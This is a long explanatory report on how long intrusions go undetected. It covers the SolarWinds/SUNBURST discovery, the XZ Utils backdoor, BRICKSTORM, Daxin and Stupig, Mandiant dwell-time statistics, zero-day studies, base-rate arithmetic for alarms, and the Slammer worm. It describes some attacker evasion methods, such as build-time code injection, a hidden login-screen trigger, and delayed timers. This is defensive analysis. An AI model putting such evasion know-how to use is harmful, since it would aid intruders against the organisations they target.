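At Palo Alto Networks, security software stopped an attempt to run Cobalt Strike on an Orion server. Unit 42, the company's research team, describes this as a successful defence. It did protect the company, but the intruders had planned for the loss of Cobalt Strike, and SUNBURST remained undiscovered everywhere else.

Palo Alto Networks is probably the customer the SEC calls "Cybersecurity Firm B". That firm told SolarWinds in October that Orion's BusinessLayer had contacted a website and downloaded a malicious file. The SEC also dates the incident itself to October, so the identification is likely but not certain.

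SolarWinds employees immediately noticed that the breach resembled the Justice Department's case. An email of 14 October, which reached Brown two days later, described the two as similar. On 5 November several people said the same in a group chat of more than a dozen employees, and one hoped the new case might explain the earlier one.

On a call later that day, the customer asked the same question, whether SolarWinds had ever seen Orion behave like this. An employee who had worked on the earlier case said it had not. A manager had told him not to mention that case. "Well I just lied," he wrote to a colleague during the call. SolarWinds' staff suggested that the customer had failed to install an earlier patch. The customer replied that an unknown vulnerability seemed to be involved and urged SolarWinds to treat the case as the work of an outside attacker.

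The SEC argues that by October SolarWinds knew, or should have known, that intruders had breached its own systems. The messages show only that employees had connected two attacks and were worried about Orion. None of the quoted messages about the two attacks suggests that someone had tampered with the build. The judge ruled that SolarWinds did not have to update its warnings to investors after the two incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds*.

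### Why SolarWinds' engineers found nothing

The engineers were looking for a programming mistake in Orion that an outsider could exploit. But SUNSPOT inserted the backdoor while Orion was being built and put the original source file back afterwards, so an engineer who read the code for the BusinessLayer would have seen only what SolarWinds' own programmers had written. After June, newly built copies of Orion were clean too, and only the copies that customers had already downloaded still contained SUNBURST.

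To find the backdoor, someone had to examine the finished program, or build Orion again on a separate system and compare the results. SolarWinds adopted the second method after the attack, and now builds its software in three separate environments with different credentials and compares the results. Repeating a calculation on an uninfected computer would have exposed fast16 in the same way.

The investigation of the Justice Department's case also turned up numerous real vulnerabilities in Orion, some of them years old, and any of them might have seemed to explain the attack. In September 2020 an engineering manager asked Brown and others to accept the risk of old problems in Orion because new ones were arriving faster than his teams could fix them. SolarWinds was also dealing with attacks on its other products. In the first half of 2020, attackers entered the systems of at least nine companies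 that used its remote-management tools, each time with correct passwords on the first attempt. SolarWinds never found out where the passwords came from.

The two Orion cases got little attention from senior managers. SolarWinds scored incidents from 0 to 3 and referred those scoring 2 or more to the chief executive. An attack that could affect several customers was supposed to score at least 2. Staff scored both cases 0, the second because they treated it as a problem for one customer even though they had linked it to the first. According to the SEC, Brown did not tell the chief executive about either case.

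Between December 2019 and December 2020, the intruders also copied about seven million emails from more than 70 SolarWinds employees, including members of the security team. They may therefore have known about the Justice Department's questions, which reached SolarWinds in the same month that the intruders removed their code from the build system. Nobody has shown that the questions led them to remove it, and Microsoft's explanation, that the intruders already had enough victims, fits the timing equally well.

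### A month at Mandiant

Zetter reconstructed Mandiant's investigation in a second WIRED article, in May 2023. On 10 November 2020 an analyst received a routine alert that an employee's account had enrolled a new phone in the system that supplies login codes for the company's private network. Employees did this whenever they bought a phone, and Mandia told Congress that such alerts were common when popular new models came out (*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, 2021). Zetter wrote in the abstract of a later talk, *Sun Stroke*, that many others would have ignored the alert.

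The analyst looked more closely because the new phone had no number. She found that the account had logged in twice at the same time, once with the new phone and once with the employee's own. The employee told the security team that the new phone was not his, according to *FireEye Breach Discovery* (r-dube, 2021), a summary of press reports. Someone else had his password and had enrolled a phone to receive the codes.

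Mandia dated the discovery of the intrusion to late November. He may have meant when the company understood that it was dealing with more than one stolen account, or he may have been imprecise.

More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the case. They soon suspected a foreign intelligence service, because the intruders went after particular people and information and used methods designed to defeat forensic tools. For a month, one explanation after another of how the intruders had first got in failed. FireEye announced the breach on 8 December, before it had found the answer, because the intruders had stolen the tools it used to test customers' defences and it wanted others to be able to block those tools. Krebs on Security reported that about 300 were stolen.

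The investigators found the answer within days. Zetter writes that their lead came from one odd connection in old traffic logs. Mandia testified that they had exhausted nearly every other lead when they reached one of FireEye's SolarWinds servers. They decided to decompile the whole Orion platform. In Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020), Charles Carmakal, a Mandiant executive, says they went through 50,000 lines of code. Around 11 December they found the rogue file, which carried SolarWinds' valid signature.

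On Saturday 12 December FireEye called SolarWinds' chief executive and shared the decompiled code with Brown and others. Brown immediately connected it with both earlier cases, and testified that he needed no further analysis to do so. The code showed why the BusinessLayer had contacted outside websites, a question SolarWinds had failed to answer since June.

FireEye published its findings the next day, along with ways to detect the backdoor. It also found that SUNBURST would shut down if its lookups received certain replies, and worked with Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy to send them. The replies stopped many copies of SUNBURST but did not remove intruders who had already moved further into a network.

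### What the phone alert found

The phone alert revealed only that somebody was using an employee's account, and the investigators needed another month to find the connection to SolarWinds. Popular accounts often credit the alert with finding the whole attack. For example, My TechDecisions' *SolarWinds Attack the Largest and Most Sophisticated Ever, Microsoft CEO Says* has a heading about how two-factor authentication "helped discover the largest cyberattack ever". "Helped" is fair, since Mandiant might not have examined Orion in December without the alert.

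The Justice Department had started with a much better clue than Mandiant, because its first sign of trouble was Orion itself contacting strange websites. Volexity had also traced its case to an Orion server. By July, both had evidence pointing to Orion, but Mandiant found the backdoor first, so the quality of the first clue did not decide the outcome.

Unlike the earlier investigators, Mandiant took apart the software that SolarWinds had shipped. It had unusual reasons to go that far. The victim was a security company that employed malware specialists, the intruders had stolen its own tools, and it had recorded enough of its network activity to rule out other explanations. Volexity had lost evidence when the computers restarted. The Justice Department relied on SolarWinds, whose engineers were looking at clean source code. Expertise was not enough by itself, since Mandiant had also worked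 on the Justice Department's case in May without finding the backdoor.

"Trigger" therefore refers to two observations. The simultaneous logins and the employee's denial led Mandiant to recognise its own breach, and the malicious file in Orion led it to recognise the supply-chain compromise.

### The length of the delays

The backdoor arrived on Mandiant's own network on 28 July, 105 days before the phone alert. Finding the cause took another 31 days, bringing the total to 136. The intruders were probably not active for all of that time, since SUNBURST's waiting period would have lasted until about 10 August. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network* quotes Mandia telling the Senate that the attacker "wasn't alive every single day".

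The backdoor was first recognised 262 days after the infected file was signed, or 295 days after SUNSPOT was built. The same group had probably been active for longer than its 23 months inside SolarWinds, because its first set of tools at the think tank had gone unnoticed for several years.

The Justice Department saw the backdoor's traffic about two months after SolarWinds signed the infected file. Within about four months of the signing, Volexity had recognised an intrusion and suspected the Orion server. So for roughly three-quarters of the 262 days, somebody outside the operation had already seen an effect of the backdoor. The technical disguise explains the first two months of the delay. After that, the evidence was divided between organisations that mostly did not share it. The one company that heard from two of them told the second that it had never seen anything similar.

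## Intrusions found since 2020 and the figures on typical delays

The SolarWinds backdoor went unrecognised for 262 days after the company signed the software containing it. In 2024 a software developer caught another supply-chain compromise, a backdoor in the XZ Utils compression tools, only 33 days after its release. Investigators have since found BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that stayed in networks for more than a year on average. They have also found a computer in Taiwan with two backdoors that may date from 2013. Mandiant's yearly figures put the typical delay at about two weeks, but they exclude undiscovered intrusions.

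### XZ Utils: caught after 33 days

XZ Utils is free software that many Linux systems use to compress files. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how somebody using the name Jia Tan gradually took over the project. Tan's first patch, sent on 29 October 2021, was harmless, and more followed. In 2022 other correspondents complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand the project to a new maintainer. These correspondents were probably invented, since many of their email addresses appear nowhere else online. By the end of that year Tan could change the code directly.

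On 23 February 2024 Tan added the backdoor, disguised as files for testing the compression software. Compression projects normally include such files, and reviewers seldom examine them closely. The next day Tan released version 5.6.0. Its download package included an altered build script that extracted the backdoor from the test files. This script was missing from the public source code.

The target was sshd, the program that lets people log in to a Linux computer remotely. Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified sshd to load a library that uses the XZ library, which sshd does not otherwise use. On those systems, the attacker could have run commands without logging in.

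Andres Freund found the backdoor while measuring the speed of other software. He wanted as little as possible running on his machine, he explained in a comment in *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024). He saw sshd using a surprising amount of processor time, although it was only rejecting logins with wrong usernames. A profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, traced the work to the XZ library but could not identify the function responsible. Freund then remembered an odd error that the memory-checking tool Valgrind had reported a few weeks earlier, during his tests of the Postgres database.

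Freund denied the popular story that he noticed his own logins slowing down, though logins did become slower. In his 29 March warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a rejected login took 0.3 seconds before the update and 0.8 seconds after. The backdoor spent much of the extra time searching the computer's memory for the functions it needed.

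Freund had told Debian and other distributors the day before, 33 days after the release of version 5.6.0 and two years and five months after Tan's first patch. The 33-day figure is the better measure of how long the malware went undetected, because Tan's early patches still look harmless. The operation, however, ran for the full two years and five months before anybody suspected Tan.

Other people had seen an effect of the backdoor before Freund understood it. On 4 March, nine days after the release, Valgrind errors appeared on Red Hat's versions of Linux, at the exact point where the backdoor started. Reports of faults in XZ Utils went to Tan, the attacker, who published a supposed fix on 8 March that Cox calls a misdirection. The next day Tan removed the real cause by replacing the test files, saying this would make them easier to reproduce.

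Users of Gentoo, another Linux distribution, saw crashes on the day of the release, but a genuine bug, not the backdoor, seems to have caused them. Gentoo had not modified sshd, so the backdoor did not affect it.

Freund said the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". The backdoor stayed inactive if someone started sshd by hand in an ordinary terminal, so an engineer who tried to reproduce the delay that way would not have seen it. On Freund's older computer, sshd started in about 0.01 seconds with the backdoor inactive and 0.5 seconds with it active. If the backdoor had searched memory much faster, he would probably have had no reason to investigate.

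Programmers also came close to blocking the attack without discovering it. On 29 February one of them proposed that the library connecting sshd to XZ stop loading XZ, as part of a general effort to reduce the library's dependencies. The project accepted the change on 5 March. If the change had reached users before the backdoored version of XZ did, the attack would apparently have failed, but Tan would still have been a trusted maintainer.

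The short delay before discovery also limited the damage. Most distributions that had adopted the new version had put it only in pre-release editions, and Tan was still asking distributors to adopt it on the day Freund reported the backdoor.

### BRICKSTORM: more than a year on devices that nobody watched

Freund could inspect every program on his own machine, but few organisations can do that with their appliances, the ready-made devices that serve as firewalls, remote-access gateways or storage systems. Most appliances cannot run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches the programs on ordinary computers and reports suspicious behaviour. Many organisations also lack a complete list of their appliances.

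BRICKSTORM was built for such places. In March 2025, Mandiant began investigating a series of break-ins involving it. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) report in *Another BRICKSTORM* that the intruders had gone undetected for 393 days on average. The paper links the break-ins to China, as do the US and Canadian governments. The intruders often started on an appliance and moved on to VMware servers, which run many virtual machines (simulated computers) for an organisation.

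Several of their methods left little for defenders to notice.

- They logged in with valid passwords, some of them probably captured on the appliances.
- In at least two cases they copied virtual machines that held an organisation's login credentials. They could read the files in a copy without switching it on, so its security software never ran.
- They used different command-and-control domains for each victim, much as the SolarWinds intruders had done.
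- One copy of BRICKSTORM had a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead. The intruders installed it after the victim had started investigating them.

Some organisations found the BRICKSTORM backdoor by searching their backups for code patterns that Mandiant had identified in earlier cases. In several investigations, the intruders had already deleted the backdoor, and only old backups showed that it had been there.

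CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the National Security Agency and Canada's cybersecurity centre, describes one intrusion in detail. On 11 April 2024 the intruders used a web shell, a script for controlling a server through its website, and by the next day they had reached the internal network. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, 510 days after the first recorded activity. The intrusion probably lasted longer, because the web shell was already on the server when that activity began. The records do not show who put it there, when, or how.

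Finding one infected device did not always reveal the whole intrusion. In September 2025 Volexity found BRICKSTORM on a victim's file-storage appliance. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the intruders had been reaching it through addresses assigned by the victim's remote-access system. VPN Central's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls* reports that Volexity later discovered the intruders had also broken into the company that managed the victim's computers and infected its firewall. If the investigation had stopped at the victim's network, the intruders could have come back through that company.

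A related group exploited a zero-day in Dell's backup software for at least 18 months, from mid-2024 until Dell issued a fix in 2026. The flaw was an administrator password built into the product. CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers exploited a Dell zero-day for 18 months before anyone noticed* (2026) adds that by September 2025 the group had started replacing BRICKSTORM with Grimbolt, a newer backdoor that is harder to analyse. Yoder and colleagues published their code patterns for finding BRICKSTORM that same month, so some victims who then searched for it may have been looking for the wrong program.

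### What 90 days of logs show of a 393-day intrusion

Companies that keep logs for the usual 90 days no longer have a record of the break-in if they find the intruder on day 393. If they kept logs longer, they could see more of the intrusion.

| Logs kept for | Oldest surviving entry | Days missing from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Day 303 | 303 |
| 180 days | Day 213 | 213 |
| 365 days | Day 28 | 28 |
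| 400 days | A week before the break-in | 0 |

Mandiant advises organisations to keep administrative logs from network devices for at least a year. A year is much better than 90 days, but by the time a BRICKSTORM intrusion of average length was discovered, the logs from its first four weeks, including the break-in, would already be gone.

Investigators can trace an intrusion back further than the ordinary logs go, because some evidence survives elsewhere. Yoder and colleagues recommend a Windows record of user access that often goes back much further than the usual event logs, and old backups can contain a copy of the malware. Such evidence may not show how the intruder got in, and Mandiant could not determine this in many of the BRICKSTORM cases. The average of 393 days is probably too low, because the first trace was likely lost in some cases.

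Missing logs also make it harder to repair the damage. An organisation that doesn't know how intruders got in cannot be sure it has closed the way in. Mandiant warns that an organisation may have to assume the worst, and tell its customers so, if it cannot prove which data the intruders took.

### Daxin and Stupig: thirteen years, or much less

In May 2026 Symantec found two backdoors on a computer at the Taiwanese subsidiary of a multinational high-tech manufacturer. One was Daxin, which Symantec had first described in 2022 as the most advanced malware it had seen from an attacker linked to China. The other, Stupig, was new. Symantec's *Daxin Returns* (2026) suggests they may have gone undetected on the network for 13 years.

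Daxin waits for a legitimate connection from outside and takes it over to carry its own encrypted messages, instead of contacting a command-and-control server as most backdoors do. It can also pass commands along a chain of infected computers, so the intruders can control machines that have no direct link to the internet.

Stupig hides in the Windows login screen. It poses as a keyboard layout, which Windows loads when the computer starts, and the keyboard still works normally. If someone types a username that begins with "stupig", Windows runs the rest as a command with full system privileges. It then reports a failed login, so the only trace in the security log is a failed attempt under an odd name.

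Symantec discovered Stupig because it had begun receiving telemetry from the computer. Its records contained none from before 12 May 2026, and its software detected Stupig 16 days later, on 28 May. On 1 June it found a second copy in another folder, with a name one character longer than the genuine Windows keyboard file's. Either the intruders had added the copy in response to the first detection, or it had been there all along as a spare.

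The figure of 13 years comes from compile timestamps. Daxin's compile and signature timestamps are both from January 2013, and Stupig's compile timestamp is from February 2013. The matching dates make forgery less likely, but they are evidence only of when the attackers built the programs. The Daxin file is identical to the one Symantec described in 2022, so the attackers were using the same build in more than one place and could have installed it in Taiwan at any time after January 2013. They probably got in through a login portal running Java software from 2009 to 2011. The software's age doesn't date the break-in either, because the portal was still running it when Symantec investigated.

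The discovery lag could therefore be anything from a few weeks to 13 years and 4 months. The attackers seem more likely to have installed the tool before 2022, since after that year they would have been choosing one that Symantec had already exposed. That would make the lag at least four years. There is no similar reason to think 2013 more likely than, say, 2019.

For the last four of those years, Symantec could already recognise Daxin, and it could probably have found it on this computer as soon as the computer started reporting. The organisations that found BRICKSTORM in their backups were also looking for a program that was already known. Once defenders can recognise a program, any further delay depends on which machines they examine.

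### Mandiant's medians

Both cases are far from typical of the break-ins that Mandiant investigates, which had a median dwell time of 14 days in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and also for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and so enter a company's network with its permission. Several of these workers remained for more than a year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

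The overall median had fallen for more than a decade before it began to rise again.

| Year | Median dwell time in days |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 |
| 2015 | 146 |
| 2019 | 56 |
| 2020 | 24 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| 2022 | 16 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

The figures for 2011, 2019 and 2020 come from Infosecurity Magazine (2021), the one for 2015 from SecurityWeek, and the one for 2021 from SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* (2022). The rest come from Mandiant.

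Better detection explains only part of the fall. In a 2021 press release carried by Zawya, FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, also credited the surge in ransomware. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to reveal themselves, usually soon after breaking in. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives a 2024 median of 5 days for cases where the attackers themselves told the victim. More ransomware lowers the overall median even if defenders are no better at finding spies.

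The share of victims who found the intruder themselves fell from 59% in the investigations for 2020 to 37% in those for 2022, even though the median delay dropped from 24 days to 16. The share was 43% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. In 2025, outsiders such as the police or a security company told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attackers did so in 14%.

In 2025, intrusions went undiscovered for a median of about 9 days when victims found them themselves and 25 days when outsiders reported them. Help Net Security writes that the median for outsiders' reports had more than doubled, from 11 days in 2024. But Kutscher gave 2024 medians of 26 days for outsiders' reports and 10 days for victims' own discoveries. The 11-day figure may include cases in which attackers announced themselves. If so, detection by outsiders took about as long in both years.

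Mandiant attributes the rise since 2023 largely to more cases of espionage and North Korean workers, so it likewise may not mean that defenders have become worse. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share the year before. The share of intrusions lasting between a week and six months grew, while the share found within a week fell slightly.

The 393-day figure for BRICKSTORM is a mean, so it also can't be compared directly with the 14-day median. A few very long intrusions can raise a mean a great deal. The median depends only on the case in the middle, so it would still have been 14 days if the longest intrusion of 2025 had lasted ten years instead of one.

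### What the medians leave out

Mandiant's figures cover intrusions that somebody found and Mandiant then investigated. As SecurityWeek pointed out about an earlier edition, they reflect one company's cases and are not complete global statistics. They may leave out short intrusions, because a company whose software blocks an intruder within an hour may never call an outside investigator, and long ones, because a company with poor records may find nothing to investigate. The median could therefore be too high or too low.

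Intrusions that are still hidden can only bias the median delay downwards. In an invented example, nine intrusions begin on 1 January every year. Defenders find eight of them after 3, 5, 8, 20, 60, 400, 700 and 1,500 days, and never find the ninth. The true median is 60 days, because four intrusions last less time and four last longer. A firm that investigates every intrusion anyone finds would publish lower medians, because it could not count the intrusions still hidden.

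| Year | Dwell times of the intrusions found that year | Published median |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 5, 8, 20, 60 | 8 |
| Second to fourth | 3, 5, 8, 20, 60, 400, 700 | 20 |
| Fifth and later | 3, 5, 8, 20, 60, 400, 700, 1,500 | 40 |

The published median rises from 8 days to 40 because older intrusions gradually come to light, even though neither the attackers nor the defenders have changed. It never reaches 60 days because one intrusion in nine is never found. The published median is furthest from 60 days in the first year, so the statistics are least reliable for a new kind of attack. They can also worsen when defenders improve, because a new scanner that uncovers many old infections adds long dwell times to the figures for the year it comes into use.

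BRICKSTORM has already partly followed this pattern. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that when Mandiant released its scanner in September 2025, its chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, expected companies to keep finding current and past infections for one to two years. In 2026 Google analyst Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that fewer than a dozen organisations were known to have been attacked through the Dell flaw, and that others had probably been compromised without knowing it.

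### How long zero-days stay unknown

*Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, used Symantec's records of files that had appeared on 11 million computers to check whether malicious files known to exploit particular flaws had appeared before those flaws became public. It found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to have been used as zero-days. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest had lasted 30 months. Attackers exploited the Dell flaw for at least 18 months, which is longer than that average but within the range the study found.

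These discoveries were possible only because Symantec had kept records of files that looked harmless when they first appeared. The method missed any attack whose files no one later identified as malicious, so it could not show how many zero-day attacks there were in total.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used rare data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws not yet publicly known. The data came from people who had developed or held the exploits. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years from the discovery of the flaw until it became public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. These figures measure how long the flaws stayed secret, not how long attacks lasted, since someone can hold an exploit for years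 without using it.

Mandiant estimates that attackers now begin exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its fix. The average was 63 days after the fix in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security. It includes flaws that attackers began using only after the fix, so it does not mean that a typical zero-day stays secret for only a week.

Ablon and Bogart could also partly avoid the bias that affects dwell times. Many of the flaws in their data were still secret, so they used survival analysis, a method used in medical studies when some patients are still alive at the end. A flaw still secret after eight years counted as lasting at least eight years instead of being left out. Applying the same correction to intrusions would require a list of those still undetected, which only the intruders could supply.

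## Why early signs were dismissed and what finally set off recognition

In at least four of the cases from the Morris worm to XZ Utils, somebody noticed an effect of the malware before anyone recognised it as hostile. Most of these people attributed the effect to something harmless, such as a hardware fault or an ordinary bug. That was often reasonable, because faults are far more common than intrusions.

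| Case | Start | First notice | Recognition | Understanding | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Evening of 2 November 1988 | Soon after 10pm | By 11:40pm | 4 November 1988 | Overloaded computers |
| Fast16 | By August 2005 | Unknown | 2019 | April to May 2026 | A search of old malware and a name in a leaked list |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | By November 2007 | Unknown | About late 2012 | February 2013 | A search of old samples for relatives of known malware |
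| Stuxnet 1.x | 22 June 2009 | Probably 22 July 2009 | June 2010 | November 2010 | Crashes on many computers in one network |
| SolarWinds | 24 March 2020 (infected file signed) | Late May 2020 | About 11 December 2020 | December 2020 to May 2021 | A phone alert, then a malicious file in Orion |
| XZ Utils | 24 February 2024 | 4 March 2024 | By 28 March 2024 | From 29 March 2024 | Failed logins that used too much processor time |
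| BRICKSTORM | On average 393 days before discovery | Not published | From March 2025 | September 2025, with gaps | Varied; for some victims, a search of old backups |
| Daxin and Stupig in Taiwan | Between January 2013 and May 2026 | May 2026 | May 2026 | Incomplete | Telemetry from a computer that had sent none before |

Malware that nobody has found is missing from this table, as it is from the dwell-time statistics.

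### What set off recognition

People discovered the Morris worm because it overloaded computers, and later versions of Stuxnet because they caused crashes. These effects were unintended, and a more careful author might have avoided them. A crash by itself is weak evidence of malware, since computers crash for many reasons. Ulasen suspected malware only once he knew that many computers had the same fault.

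The SolarWinds and XZ backdoors were discovered because someone investigated a small anomaly. Other people had already seen evidence that was at least as good. The Justice Department had noticed strange Orion traffic before SolarWinds was exposed, and Valgrind errors had appeared on Red Hat's systems before XZ was. The FireEye analyst and Freund kept investigating until they found an explanation that fit what they had seen.

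Searches through old files turned up Stuxnet 0.5, fast16 and some of the BRICKSTORM infections. These searches depend on archives that keep files nobody thought were dangerous. According to The Hacker News (2026), fast16 was uploaded to VirusTotal on 8 October 2016, so it would have been there for nine and a half years before anyone explained it. Searchers also need to know what to look for, and Symantec and SentinelLABS both looked for features they knew from other malware. The method therefore works best on malware related to programs that somebody has already studied.

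Symantec discovered Daxin and Stupig when it extended its monitoring to a computer it had not covered. How long they went undiscovered probably depended mostly on when that monitoring began.

The longest lags, about five years for Stuxnet 0.5 and fourteen for fast16, ended only when researchers went looking. Both programs hid their effects well enough that victims might never have exposed them. The eight cases suggest that waiting for a visible fault is a poor way to find a program built to avoid causing one, though they are too few to estimate how often each kind of trigger leads to discovery.

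### Why the harmless explanation is usually right

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms if intrusions are rare. Stefan Axelsson (2000) applied this old statistical result to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base rate is the share of all events that are hostile, and people tend to forget it when they judge an alarm.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real. This is P(I | A), the probability of an intrusion (I) if there is an alarm (A). P(A | I) is the probability of an alarm if there is an intrusion.

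P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Suppose that one record in a million is hostile. The detector raises an alarm for 99% of hostile records and for 0.1% of harmless ones. In 100 million records, it would produce these alarms:

| Kind of record | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 99,999,900 | about 100,000 |

Only 99 of about 100,099 alarms are real, or one in 1,011. Catching every hostile record would hardly help, because it would add only one more real alarm. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector raised an alarm for one harmless record in a million, about half of its alarms would be real.

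Axelsson used the example of a small site with a few dozen computers, which might produce a million records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, and counted every ten records as one event. If the detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm for one in 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm for one in 1,000, the site's only security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

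Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms people will tolerate, so he turned to studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false. He also repeated the old advice that burglars should break in during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. The phone that the SolarWinds intruders enrolled at FireEye could also pass as routine, since employees enrolled new phones all the time.

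The problem is worst for new kinds of attack. Signature detection looks for patterns of known attacks, while anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual. In the tests Axelsson reviewed, some signature detectors came close to the low false-alarm rate he thought necessary, but they caught far fewer attacks of new kinds. Anomaly detectors can in principle catch new attacks, but most of those tested raised at least ten times too many false alarms. These results are more than 25 years old and don't describe current products, but Axelsson's arithmetic still applies. He also expected intrusions to make up a shrinking share of records, because faster computers produce more records while intrusions probably don't increase as quickly.

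### A reasonable dismissal and a costly rule

In the worked example, 99.9% of the detector's alarms are false, so an analyst who dismisses any one of them will almost always be right, but dismissing them all means missing every intrusion. If checking an alarm costs $50 and missing an intrusion costs $1 million, then checking 1,011 alarms costs about $50,000 and finds one intrusion on average. The checks are well worth the money because finding that intrusion avoids a $1 million loss.

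Time may be the tighter limit, since the same checks would take about 250 hours at 15 minutes each. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which are rules for how to respond to signals, as an alternative to both.

Investigators can also save time by looking for a second sign. One alarm from the detector in the example raises the chance of an intrusion from one in a million to about one in 1,000. A second, independent alarm about the same event raises it to about 50%, and a third to 99.9%. Alarms are independent if a harmless event that sets off one is no more likely than any other harmless event to set off the next. Real alarms rarely meet that standard, because a strange but harmless program can set off several at once. But even when two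 sources aren't fully independent, their agreement can justify an investigation that neither would justify alone.

This helps explain why some dismissals did more harm than others. Richard Basch ignored a single error message on the night of the Morris worm but lost only about four hours, because he investigated once there were many. SolarWinds' staff noticed that two unconnected customers had made similar complaints, but still scored each complaint as if it were an isolated alert.

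FireEye could find out whether its alert meant a stolen account or just an employee's new phone by asking that employee. The Justice Department had no such easy check, because only the supplier could explain the traffic it had seen.

The department called in two outside companies and questioned SolarWinds, so *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) is too harsh in saying that it didn't realise what it had detected "and so ignored it". The department's mistake was to stop investigating without an explanation and then buy the product. An alarm that remains unexplained after several checks is much more likely to be real than a new one, because the checks have ruled out many harmless explanations.

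### More victims, more chances

The more victims malware reaches, the more people have a chance to recognise it. Let q be the probability that any one victim recognises the malware, and n the number of victims. If victims recognise it independently of one another, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The figures below assume q is 0.5%.

| Victims | Chance that at least one recognises the intrusion |
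|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 500 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

An attacker can stay hidden longer by attacking fewer victims. Fast16 and Stuxnet 0.5 spread narrowly and stayed hidden for years, whereas researchers found the widespread later versions of Stuxnet within a year.

The SolarWinds backdoor seems to contradict the formula. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. If q were 0.5%, at least one of them would almost certainly have recognised it, but nobody did for 262 days. Even a 50% chance that all 18,000 would miss it requires a q as low as one in 26,000.

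The intrusion went unrecognised for so long partly because the intruders used the backdoor against only about 100 of these customers, so the rest had very little to notice. For 100 victims and the same q, the formula gives a 61% chance that nobody recognises the intrusion, so the long delay is unsurprising.

The victims' chances of discovering the intrusion were also not independent, because they all trusted the same signed update, and the malware waited before acting, so brief tests would miss it. Longreads' *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever* (2023) lists expert companies, including Intel, Cisco, Microsoft and Mandiant, among the organisations that the hackers reached. A security company that trusts an update's signature adds little to the chance of discovery if every other customer has trusted it too.

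Extra victims add less to the chance of recognition when they all make the same checks. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the malware can pass all of those checks. In the remaining 20% of cases, each victim has an independent 0.5% chance of recognising it. The overall chance of recognition is then about 8% with 100 victims and 20% with 1,000, and it can never rise above 20%, however many victims there are.

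A shared blind spot of this kind helped hide both BRICKSTORM, which ran on unmonitored appliances, and fast16, which antivirus programs missed. In each case, one person looking somewhere unusual would have helped more than many more people making the usual checks.

The formula also leaves out cooperation. Two victims who each have half of the evidence may be able to recognise an intrusion only by sharing it. Mandia told Congress that companies withhold information because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. He proposed a confidential system modelled on the one American pilots and air traffic controllers use to report safety problems without punishment. He also asked for protection from legal liability, which would have benefited companies like his own. But the SolarWinds case supports his main point, because the Justice Department and Volexity apparently never shared their findings with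 each other.

### Slammer: noticed in minutes, too late to stop

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 12:30am Eastern time on 25 January 2003, when it was still Friday night in much of the United States. It infected most vulnerable computers before anyone could respond. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted about 75,000 infected computers and found that the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

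Slammer exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server database software, for which Microsoft had already issued a fix. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet. Earlier worms had to open a connection to each target and wait for a reply, but a computer infected with Slammer could send copies to random addresses as fast as its internet connection allowed.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, reports that the number of computers infected by Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. Infections by Code Red, a worm from 2001, had taken 37 minutes to double. If Slammer began on one computer and kept up its early pace, it would have infected about 130 computers after a minute and 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. In practice, it slowed down because its copies were competing for bandwidth.

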